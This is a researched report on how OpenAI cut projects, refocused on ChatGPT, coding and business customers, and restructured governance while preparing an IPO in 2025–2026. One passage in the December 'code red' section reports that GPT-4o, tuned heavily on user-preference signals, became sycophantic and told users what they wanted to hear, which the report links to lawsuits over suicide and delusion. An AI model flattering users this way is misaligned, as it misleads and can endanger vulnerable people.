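# How OpenAI cut back projects and reorganised teams in 2026 while preparing to go public

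## OpenAI's business and what going public asks of it

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, the AI chatbot it released in 2022. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is still to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. It now also has a very large business, which loses about as much money as it takes in. Between December 2025 and August 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, its leaders told staff to drop secondary projects, closed or paused several well-known products, and moved safety work into other parts of the company.

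People disagree about how far commercial pressure explains those decisions, partly because the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI announced some of them, but much of the information about the rest comes from leaked memos and anonymous sources who spoke to reporters, and commentators have added their own explanations. Information about the company's finances is also limited because OpenAI is still private and doesn't publish full accounts.

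### Where the money comes from

OpenAI's most familiar source of revenue is the ChatGPT subscription. The chatbot is free to use, but some people pay monthly for stronger models and higher limits. When it announced a funding round on 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, so roughly one user in eighteen pays. Companies sign contracts on behalf of their staff, and business customers supplied more than 40% of revenue at that point. Developers pay for the API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to OpenAI's models, and the bill depends mostly on how much text goes in and out. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes and changes software on request and had over 2 million weekly users.

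OpenAI's newest source of revenue is advertising, which it introduced in ChatGPT in February 2026. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, recalled that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had once described ads as a last resort. By August the company put the ad business at $1 billion a year. 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, a Korean summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, gives a figure of $3 billion by December.

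Those advertising sums are annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for example by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. The whole company's annualised revenue was $24 billion in March, based on OpenAI's statement that it took in $2 billion a month. In August it was about $40 billion, against an estimated $47 billion for Anthropic, the rival lab that former OpenAI employees founded, according to Financial Times reporting cited in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The Anthropic estimate looks out of date in hindsight. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic later disclosed revenue of $16.96 billion for July to September. That is a pace of about $68 billion a year.

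OpenAI's latest revenue figure is roughly $50 billion, as of the end of November. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) takes it from a Wall Street Journal report that relied on anonymous sources. The figure had barely changed in two months and was about 20% below internal expectations.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are hard to compare because the companies record some sales through partners differently. In September 2026 several outlets reported annualized revenue of $70 billion for OpenAI, and in October the reported figure dropped to $50 billion, though OpenAI had not lost any sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that the $70 billion came from information for investors who wanted to see OpenAI's sales calculated by Anthropic's method. If a customer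 pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales.

Losses have grown along with sales. In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion, up almost 50% on the second, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to the reports that Dina collected. It was spending a little over two dollars for every dollar it earned. An adjusted loss leaves out some costs, often the value of shares given to employees. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts the loss at $13.5 billion for what seems to be the same quarter. The omitted costs may account for the difference, but OpenAI has published nothing that would show whether they do.

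Investors cover the gap. The round that closed on 31 March brought in $122 billion of committed capital at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. OpenAI's announcement and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) report both figures. Amazon promised $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank promised $30 billion each. But $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, so a listing could release that sum in addition to whatever OpenAI raises by selling shares.

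In November OpenAI was raising more money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Forlini, citing the Financial Times, reports that by December it was struggling to complete a $20 billion round, even after cutting both the amount and the target valuation. Still, OpenAI is unlikely to run out of money soon, since a source told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet and a projected cash burn of $45 billion for 2026.

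### Compute, and what competes for it

OpenAI spends much of its money on compute, meaning the computing capacity (mostly AI chips in data centres) used to train and run models. It needs compute to train each new model, and more every time somebody uses that model. Ordinary software costs next to nothing to serve to one more user, but every chatbot reply takes chip time. A coding agent that works for an hour takes far more. Generating a video clip also takes far more, which makes it expensive for something people do for fun.

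Money alone cannot quickly end a shortage of computing capacity. Only a handful of firms make the most advanced chips, and a data centre needs a site, a power supply and often more than a year of building. Labs therefore reserve capacity long in advance, and 박 cites about $750 billion of such commitments for OpenAI up to the end of the decade. OpenAI's funding announcement describes a flywheel in which more compute produces better models, which bring in revenue that pays for more compute. That may be right over several years, but within any one month the supply of chips is more or less fixed, and a chip being used to render video cannot also be used to answer a programmer's question or train the next model.

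In late 2025, OpenAI had many projects that needed its chips and staff. The technology analyst Evans (2026) describes its approach that year as "everything all at once yesterday". Besides ChatGPT, the API and Codex, Evans lists two app platforms, a browser (Atlas), a social video app (Sora), a hardware device being developed with Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, medical research, and advertising, which had not yet started.

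### Who controls the company

OpenAI has had a for-profit arm, controlled by its nonprofit, since 2019. The old structure capped investors' returns at 100 times their original investment, and any profit above that would have gone to the nonprofit, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. In 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, pressed it to change the plan. The version that took effect in October 2025 removed the cap on returns and left the nonprofit in charge.

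The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation. The business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them.

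The Foundation oversees OpenAI and also holds a very large stake in it. Its shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, presents this stake as a strength. His *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) argues that a more successful company leaves the nonprofit more to spend on its philanthropic work. The stake also means that the Foundation benefits from a higher share price.

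The safety duties are in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. The company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding "safety and security issues", and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board has an effective right to approve the company's actions in this area. It can halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings. The company must also report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

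It is uncertain how much these duties cover. Closing a video app is presumably ordinary business, so directors may consider shareholders as much as they like. Reorganising a safety team is a harder case for two reasons. Executives can do it without a board vote, and OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out. The same review contains evidence that the committee does use its powers. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. But the campaign found no sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has any staff of its own.

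The two boards also have nearly the same members. In July 2026 the heads of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected their appointments with the coming listing. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, only to its own board. With his appointment, two of 11 directors served only on the Foundation's board, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* (2026).

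### From private company to public one

An initial public offering, or IPO, is the first sale of a company's shares to the public on a stock exchange. The company hires investment banks, has auditors check several years of accounts, and writes a registration document. In the United States, it usually files this document as Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The company may first submit a confidential draft. SEC staff reply with questions and the company revises the draft, sometimes over several rounds, without competitors or the press seeing it. Submitting a confidential S-1 commits the company to very little, and the company can still delay the offering or withdraw.

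To go public, OpenAI must publish the S-1 at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings where executives pitch the shares to large investors. The banks collect orders and agree a price with the company, the SEC declares the registration effective, and trading begins. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 and has since postponed the listing to 2027 or later.

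The published document must include audited accounts and management's explanation of them, the main risks to the business, important contracts, top executives' pay, dealings with insiders, and how the company will use the money it raises. Buyers can sue if the document is misleading. After the listing, the company must publish quarterly and annual reports and promptly disclose major events.

Anthropic's filing gives an idea of what going public reveals. The company disclosed an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter and an adjusted operating margin of 15% for the same three months, according to Dina. On revenue of $16.96 billion, that margin is a profit of about $2.5 billion, so the choice of which costs to count changed the result by about $3 billion. Outsiders can examine that choice for Anthropic, but for OpenAI they have only the adjusted figure and whatever else leaks.

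### Why a narrower company might sell better

Investors can more easily forecast the results of a company with one or two main products and compare it with its rivals. Each loss-making experiment worsens the company's overall results, and investors may doubt that managers can run many projects well. Diversified companies tend to trade below the estimated value of their parts, which finance scholars call the "conglomerate discount", although they dispute whether diversification causes it.

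The effect of closing a product on a company's accounts depends on what happens to the chips it used. An invented company might have $10 billion of revenue and $15 billion of costs a quarter. Its video app brings in $0.1 billion and costs $1.1 billion, of which $0.9 billion is for chips.

| What the company does | Revenue ($bn) | Costs ($bn) | Loss ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the app | 10.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
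| Closes it and stops paying for the chips | 9.9 | 13.9 | 4.0 |
| Closes it but must go on paying for idle chips | 9.9 | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| Closes it and uses the chips to sell $1.2bn of coding services | 11.1 | 14.8 | 3.7 |

Because of its long commitments, OpenAI is probably closer to the last two rows than to the second. If so, closing a product helps mainly when the company has a better use for the chips. Closures also bring one-off costs, such as severance pay and broken contracts. A company that plans to list has some reason to take those costs early, before the quarters that investors will study most closely.

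Landymore contrasts Anthropic's "leaner operation" with OpenAI's "scattershot approach" and treats the difference as a reason their fortunes have diverged. This is opinion, and a comparison of two companies can't separate the benefits of focus from those of having the coding tools businesses wanted. Evans saw a case for the side projects. If models are becoming a commodity that several labs can supply, OpenAI needs something more durable to sell, and the projects were attempts to find it. In December 2026, with its growth in question, OpenAI was still promoting its breadth, describing itself to Forlini as an "increasingly diversified business" and pointing to advertising and cybersecurity.

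## December 2025: the "code red" to improve ChatGPT

On 1 December 2025 Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red", the company's highest level of internal urgency. ChatGPT had to improve quickly, and other projects would have to wait. About two weeks earlier Google had released its new flagship model, Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on several widely watched tests. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a line of the memo reported by the news site The Information: "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT."

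Most of what outsiders know about the internal memo comes from reports in The Information and the Wall Street Journal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) also cites its own source, who said Altman had called for a "surge" to improve the chatbot. OpenAI's executives soon confirmed the code red by discussing it in public. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told a conference a week after the memo that the code red would force the company to "focus" (Fortune, 2025).

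### What Altman asked for

Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster and more reliable, to answer a wider range of questions, and to offer better personalisation, which means drawing on earlier conversations and stored facts about the user. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans*, which follows The Information's account, adds image generation to the list. Google's image generator, Nano Banana, had been a hit since August.

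To improve ChatGPT, OpenAI temporarily moved staff onto it and held daily calls about it, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. The company postponed other work, including advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Altman wrote that OpenAI would delay these projects rather than scrap them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). A week later, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported for the Journal, in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, that Altman also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks.

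According to their article, which Low (2025) reposted at length in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, Altman's memo made "better use of user signals" in training the top priority. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and it does this millions of times a day. OpenAI can train a model on those choices to produce more of the kind of answers people pick. Altman also wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models in much the same way, by having visitors choose between two answers to the same question.

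Improving ChatGPT in December partly meant making answers that people prefer, but experience with GPT-4o had already shown that those are not always better answers. OpenAI had used this method heavily on GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions were barely better at science or reasoning in internal tests, yet did far better than expected on LM Arena. Daily use of ChatGPT also rose sharply. But GPT-4o became sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear, and families of users who had died by suicide or become delusional sued the company. Some staff had warned that relying too heavily on user signals could make the model unsafe. OpenAI says that it now balances user feedback with expert review and safety testing, and that it is still unclear how far chatbots cause mental illness.

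### How serious the threat was

ChatGPT was still far ahead of Gemini in late 2025, but Gemini was growing faster. Google reported 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app, up from 450 million in July, while OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users. The gap was wider than those numbers suggest, because a weekly count leaves out people who use ChatGPT only once or twice a month. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) cites web traffic estimates of 5.84 billion visits to ChatGPT in November, down for the second time that year, and 1.35 billion to Gemini, up 14% from October.

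OpenAI may already have lost its lead among business customers. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share of that market at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. OpenAI disputes those numbers and points out that Menlo has invested in Anthropic.

Gemini 3 explains the timing of the memo better than the worry behind it, because OpenAI had already declared a "code orange" over ChatGPT in October, before Gemini 3 came out. Orange is the middle level of OpenAI's internal alarms, between yellow and red. Executives then wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to New York Times reporting cited by Gizmodo. They also aimed for one billion weekly users by then, a target ChatGPT missed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

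OpenAI had declared code reds before. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told Bloomberg that leaders had used the label when they wanted everyone to focus on a single goal (*OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). Kahn and colleagues mention earlier code reds over the Chinese lab DeepSeek and over Anthropic's Claude.

Some of OpenAI's trouble lay in pre-training, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous amount of data. Eight weeks of work on ChatGPT's speed and personality could not have done much about that. Google credited part of Gemini 3's improvement to pre-training, while Kahn and colleagues reported rumours that several of OpenAI's own large pre-training runs in 2025 had produced nothing better than its existing models. In an August 2026 interview with TIME, which ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is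 slowing down* quotes, Altman conceded that OpenAI had made missteps in product direction and had fallen behind on pre-training.

### An eight-week push that lasted fourteen

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo. Executives had overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve it, according to the Journal article that Low reposted. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products as CEO of applications, said that OpenAI had been working on the model for months and that its release date was not directly linked to the code red, though the extra staff and attention had helped. OpenAI released a new image generator on 16 December.

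On the day GPT-5.2 came out, Altman told CNBC that "Gemini 3 has had less of an impact on our metrics than we feared," according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. OpenAI planned to end the code red in late January with another release, but in February Simo was still hoping to ship the model that would end it.

That model was GPT-5.4, released in the first week of March. Heath (2026), in *Liz Reid on where Google Search ends and Gemini begins*, broke the news on 6 March that the code red was over, nearly fourteen weeks after it began. Makwana (2026), in *OpenAI ends ‘Code Red’; ChatGPT Adult Mode put on hold again*, summarises Heath's report and links the ending to the new model. Although the code red was meant to improve a consumer chatbot, GPT-5.4 stood out largely for what it offered companies. Fortune (2026) highlighted its ability to operate computers and software on its own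 and to work through multi-step tasks.

### What became of the delayed projects

Advertising came back first. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, ten weeks after the memo and almost a month before the code red ended. The ads went to logged-in adults on the free tier and on Go, a low-cost subscription (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). In March the company announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by 11 August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

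It is unclear how long the code red delayed advertising, because OpenAI had been testing several kinds of ads before the memo but had not announced a launch date. OpenAI went ahead with ads while the code red was still on, which suggests that Altman had never seen advertising as a distraction to be eliminated. The worry in December may have been about timing, since ads could have pushed users towards other chatbots just when Gemini was looking attractive.

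OpenAI did eventually close Pulse, which did research overnight based on a user's past chats and connected apps, such as a calendar, and presented the results as cards in the morning. OpenAI released a preview in September 2025 to subscribers on Pro, one of its more expensive plans, and planned to offer it next on the cheaper Plus plan. Pulse was still only for Pro users when the company announced its retirement. In the undated notice, *ChatGPT Pulse*, OpenAI gives them 14 days and points them to scheduled tasks, a ChatGPT feature that can produce a similar daily briefing. The company says it is retiring Pulse because updates work best when users can steer them and act on them. That sounds like an ordinary product decision, and it would be a stretch to blame the code red, although three months of delay can't have helped Pulse find an audience.

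The health and shopping agents are harder to trace because the leaks described them only by their purpose, and OpenAI released and reworked various products in both areas during 2026.

The eight-week pause applied to Sora's development but evidently not to deals involving it. On 11 December Disney announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and let Sora use its characters. When the code red ended, Makwana expected new features for the Sora app, but OpenAI later closed it. None of the published lists of delayed work includes hardware. A week after the memo, Altman told journalists over lunch that OpenAI's real contest would be with Apple, over devices.

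### The dispute over long-term research

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's emphasis on ChatGPT was taking resources from other research and causing senior staff to leave. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reprints the article, which draws on accounts from ten current and former employees. OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" before they can start a project. Several people close to the company said that in the months before the article, researchers who did not work on large language models (the kind of model behind ChatGPT) often had their requests refused or got too little compute to test their ideas. The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E also felt neglected. One former senior employee described feeling like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

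The newspaper named three people who had left over the change in strategy, of whom Jerry Tworek is the clearest example. He was a vice-president of research who had led work on reasoning models, and he wanted to pursue continuous learning, in which models keep learning from new data without losing what they already know. People close to him said that leaders turned down his requests for more staff and compute, leading to a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. But people familiar with the dispute also said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing kind of model more promising, which is the kind of judgement a chief scientist is expected to make.

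The other two departures are weaker evidence. Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy, moved to Anthropic in January. Two people said she had faced the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT, which has little to do with the compute available for other research. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in 2025 and suggested that OpenAI was drifting from impartial economic research towards work that promoted the company.

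OpenAI rejected the newspaper's account. Chen said that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects not tied to any one product. In a February interview with the newsletter Sources, Simo said that the code red applied only to the ChatGPT and product research teams, not to the long-term research groups.

Chen and the unhappy researchers could both be right. OpenAI could spend most of its compute on long-term research but give nearly all of that share to language models, leaving little for researchers with other ideas. Chen gave no breakdown that would show whether this is the case. The code red could at most have strengthened an existing preference, because one of the newspaper's sources described projects winding down over the whole of the previous year.

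The Journal had described a similar split in December. It said Simo and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, wanted more resources for ChatGPT, while researchers cared more about reaching artificial general intelligence. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied any conflict and said the company plans to spread the benefits of that technology through wide use of its tools.

### Why "focus on ChatGPT" fits this episode

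In the code red, Altman named ChatGPT as the priority and moved people onto it. By March, when Simo told staff to drop "side quests", the company was turning towards coding tools and business customers at the expense of the consumer market, CTech's *Code red* reported. The article's title makes the two episodes easy to confuse. People often describe everything OpenAI cut in 2026 as a move to focus on ChatGPT, but that is only really accurate for the code red.

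In December 2025 Altman was reacting to a rival's product, whereas DT Next's *High-wire act* links the later cuts to preparations for a stock market listing. OpenAI had then set no listing date and would not file its confidential draft for another six months. Altman postponed advertising and shopping, which Kahn and colleagues count among the projects OpenAI was relying on to break even by 2030. A company trying to improve its accounts before selling shares would more likely have sped those up.

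OpenAI's ability to raise money depended heavily on ChatGPT's popularity. The Journal warned that if rivals kept gaining, OpenAI might not be able to pay for the computing contracts it had signed. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that the company's main protection against competitors had moved from its research to its users' habits. If that's right, losing users to Gemini would have hurt OpenAI with investors more than going a few months without advertising revenue would have.

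## March 2026: the instruction to drop "side quests"

In the second week of March 2026, shortly after the code red ended, Fidji Simo told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI was trying to do too much. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, using a video game term for optional tasks outside the main story. The Wall Street Journal published her remarks on Monday 16 March. The Information reported them the same night and said the meeting took place the previous week.

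Simo gave staff a direction but didn't say which projects would close. Altman and Mark Chen, the research chief, were still deciding what to scale back and expected to tell staff in the coming weeks, according to *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (Arámburo, 2026), a Reuters summary of the Journal's story. Meanwhile, journalists drew up their own lists. Tech Brew's *OpenAI's new main quest is an old one* listed the Sora video app, the Atlas browser, shopping tools, Jony Ive's devices and an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, though OpenAI was still working on adult mode at that point. Altman quickly denied rumours that the hardware project would close.

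### Simo's reasons

Simo's main reason was Anthropic's success with businesses, which she called a "wake-up call". Anthropic had launched far fewer products than OpenAI and had stayed out of image and video generation. It had done well with Claude Code, a coding agent, and Cowork, an agent for other kinds of computer work. Simo wanted OpenAI to catch up in productivity, "particularly productivity on the business front", as The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026) quotes her.

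She also thought OpenAI had become fragmented. In an internal memo reported a few days later, she wrote that spreading work across too many apps had slowed the company down. Current and former employees told the Journal that compute often moved between teams at short notice and that the strategy could be hard to follow. The Sora team was part of the research division even though it ran a consumer product.

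Altman had earlier compared OpenAI's approach to betting on a series of startups. But OpenAI's projects took computing chips from one another, which separate startups rarely do.

Simo told staff that the company was "very much acting as if it's a code red", but she didn't formally declare one. Calcalist's *“Code red”: OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy* quotes her adding that she doesn't think declaring codes for everything makes much sense. The Decoder's version omits the "don't think", which reverses her meaning.

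om.co's *OpenAI Has New Focus (on the IPO)* (2026), a commentary published the day after the Journal's story, argued that OpenAI had arranged the leak to impress the investors who would price its listing. The main evidence was that the Journal had "reviewed" a transcript, which the commentary took as a sign of a controlled leak. That is thin, because reporters use the word for documents from all sorts of sources. OpenAI declined to comment on the first story, but within days Simo was defending the strategy on X. When new bets such as Codex start to work, she wrote, "it's very important to double down on them and avoid distractions".

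The commentary may still be right that the coming listing influenced the strategy. OpenAI had reason to pursue business revenue both because investors would like it and because Anthropic was winning it, so its choice of direction can't show which reason mattered more.

### What "core business" meant

Accounts of the instruction differ on what OpenAI's staff should focus on. Arámburo's headline uses "core business", but the article uses "coding and business users". Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Simo wanted to pause all side quests in favour of coding and business users. In April, Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) shortened her message to "the core business", without defining the term.

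By August the instruction came from Altman instead, and its focus had changed. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) and Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) both report that he had told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. Both articles draw on the same Financial Times story, so they count as one source on this point.

| Date in 2026 | Account | Who gave the instruction | What staff should focus on |
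|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Arámburo, citing the Journal | Simo | "coding and business users" |
| 25 March | Axios, citing CNBC | Simo | coding and business users |
| 3 April | Axios | Simo | "the core business" |
| August | TNW, citing the Financial Times | Altman | "the core ChatGPT business" |
| August | Engadget, citing the Financial Times | Altman | "its core ChatGPT business" |

Altman's own words don't settle the matter. Neither TNW nor Engadget quotes him directly, and the Journal's "side quests" quote came from Simo. His best-known statement about priorities is the December memo about ChatGPT, which came three months before the meeting. According to DT Next, he wrote on social media in April that OpenAI wanted to be a platform for "every company, scientist, entrepreneur, and person".

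According to a New York Times report reprinted by DT Next, Altman reviewed OpenAI's projects with Simo and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer. They settled on Codex as a product to sell to businesses, a simpler ChatGPT inside a "superapp", and advertising. A report from The Information, quoted in Parekh's *AI*, describes changes Altman made around the time Sora closed as part of a move towards coding and business services. In August, when the ChatGPT wording appeared, a source told Axios that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was building a leadership team to overtake Anthropic in business adoption (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026).

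The evidence suggests that the March instruction was to focus on coding and business customers. The August wording probably conflates Altman's December memo about ChatGPT with Simo's March speech. Gizmodo's early report, *OpenAI Reportedly Pivoting to a Focus on Business and Productivity Only*, had already credited the message to "Sam Altman and the other leaders", although the words it quoted were Simo's. Alternatively, Altman may have given staff a later instruction that only the Financial Times reported.

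The two descriptions are also closer than they look, because OpenAI sells ChatGPT to companies as well as to individuals. By June, it was planning to turn ChatGPT itself into the superapp, according to Goria (2026), in *OpenAI readies ‘superapp’ pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports*. That summer, someone could reasonably have called all of this the ChatGPT business. In March, though, a member of the Sora team who heard "focus on ChatGPT" might have expected to keep making video for a consumer chatbot, but OpenAI was about to stop that work too.

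### Codex and the superapp

Codex was the clearest winner. Simo wrote in March that it had more than two million weekly users, roughly four times as many as in January, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. It was still small next to ChatGPT, which had about 900 million weekly users, or roughly 450 for every Codex user. OpenAI was betting that each Codex user might be worth more, since a company may pay far more for an agent that does part of a programmer's job than a person will pay for a chatbot.

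OpenAI also expected Codex to be useful to people who don't write software. A coding agent is a model plus a program, often called a harness, that lets the model open files, run commands and check the results. The same setup can sort a folder of invoices or build a spreadsheet. Heath (2026), who interviewed the Codex team in the week OpenAI announced Sora's closure, writes that the company was moving resources from "side bets" to coding agents because it had realised how much else the agents could do. Such wider use was still mostly a hope in March. The Decoder guessed that tasks other than coding made up a low single-digit percentage of Codex use.

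OpenAI planned to combine ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas in a single desktop "superapp" to bring those other uses to more people. A user would be able to ask a question, hand over a task and have the agent use a website without switching programs, and OpenAI would have fewer products to maintain. Brockman temporarily led the work, and Simo was responsible for getting the app to customers. Anthropic already offered its chatbot, Claude Code and Cowork in one desktop app.

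The June plan went further and called for overhauling ChatGPT before OpenAI's listing to make it more than a question-and-answer chatbot, Goria reports, citing the Financial Times. OpenAI could then offer agents to ChatGPT users who would never have downloaded a coding tool. Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, had told Tech Brew in March that ChatGPT's consumer features would increasingly serve as a "funnel" to business sales.

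### Selling through consultants and private equity

OpenAI was also changing how it sold to large companies. In February it announced partnerships with the consulting firms McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini to help clients adopt Frontier, its platform for business agents. It was in advanced talks with four investment firms, TPG, Advent International, Bain Capital and Brookfield, about a joint venture worth around $10 billion, according to Reuters, cited by om.co.

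Private equity firms buy companies, try to make them more profitable and later sell them. Each of the four owns stakes in many businesses, so one agreement could introduce OpenAI's products to dozens of possible customers whose owners already want to cut costs. In April, Axios described the general idea as making those businesses dependent on a lab's models and hoping they grow into big customers. Evans thinks labs turned to consultants and private equity because giving employees a tool and telling them it can do anything almost never works in a big company.

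OpenAI was adding staff while it cut projects. In the same week as the reports about side quests, the Financial Times reported that the company planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, hiring across every function.

### How far behind Anthropic it was

The disputed Menlo Ventures estimate, which puts Anthropic at 40% of the business market and OpenAI at 27%, was already circulating in December 2025. It describes the position OpenAI was trying to recover from, so it can't be used to judge the March strategy.

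Evans also cites figures from Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses and can see which AI services they buy. In March, the figures suggested that Anthropic was rapidly taking business from OpenAI. They are based on actual purchases, but only by Ramp's customers, who may not be typical. OpenAI compared relying on them to working out the global lemon market from a child's lemonade stand. Evans, who is generally sceptical of OpenAI's strategy, had also questioned whether Ramp's sample was representative.

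At a staff meeting in July, Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, acknowledged that the company had been trying to catch up in coding, according to Quartz (2026).

### What happened to revenue

Business revenue then grew faster than OpenAI had forecast. In March it was about $10 billion of the company's $25 billion a year, according to om.co. Friar had expected it to match consumer revenue by the end of 2026, but on 14 August she told shareholders that it had already moved ahead, according to an attendee cited in TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. By then, annualised revenue was $40 billion.

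If business supplied just over half of that, business revenue had doubled in about five months, from $10 billion to a little over $20 billion a year, and consumer revenue had grown by up to a third, from $15 billion to a little under $20 billion. TNW's headline, which says business revenue overtook "ChatGPT", is slightly misleading because Friar was comparing types of customer, and the business total includes what companies pay for ChatGPT.

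At a Goldman Sachs conference on 8 September, she reported that business revenue had grown 32% from June to July, against 20% for the company's overall annualised revenue, according to Estrada. She had given shareholders the same two percentages in August, so the September figures are not evidence of further growth. If business made up about half of revenue by the end of July, consumer revenue grew by roughly 10% that month, so OpenAI's consumer business was still growing quickly.

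Results for the whole third quarter show the same pattern. Business revenue doubled from the previous quarter, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), while total revenue rose by about half. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that business made up more than 50% of the quarter's total. Together, these figures imply that consumer revenue grew by around a fifth. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025.

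It is harder to say how much of this came from dropping side quests. Friar and Taylor credited the GPT-5.6 models, Codex, and ChatGPT Work, an agent for businesses. Extra staff and chips probably helped all three, but OpenAI would have released new models anyway, and Friar had already forecast that business would catch up by the end of the year. OpenAI also cut prices. Taylor told staff that some heavy users of Claude Code had ended up with "a very high bill" and started looking for an alternative.

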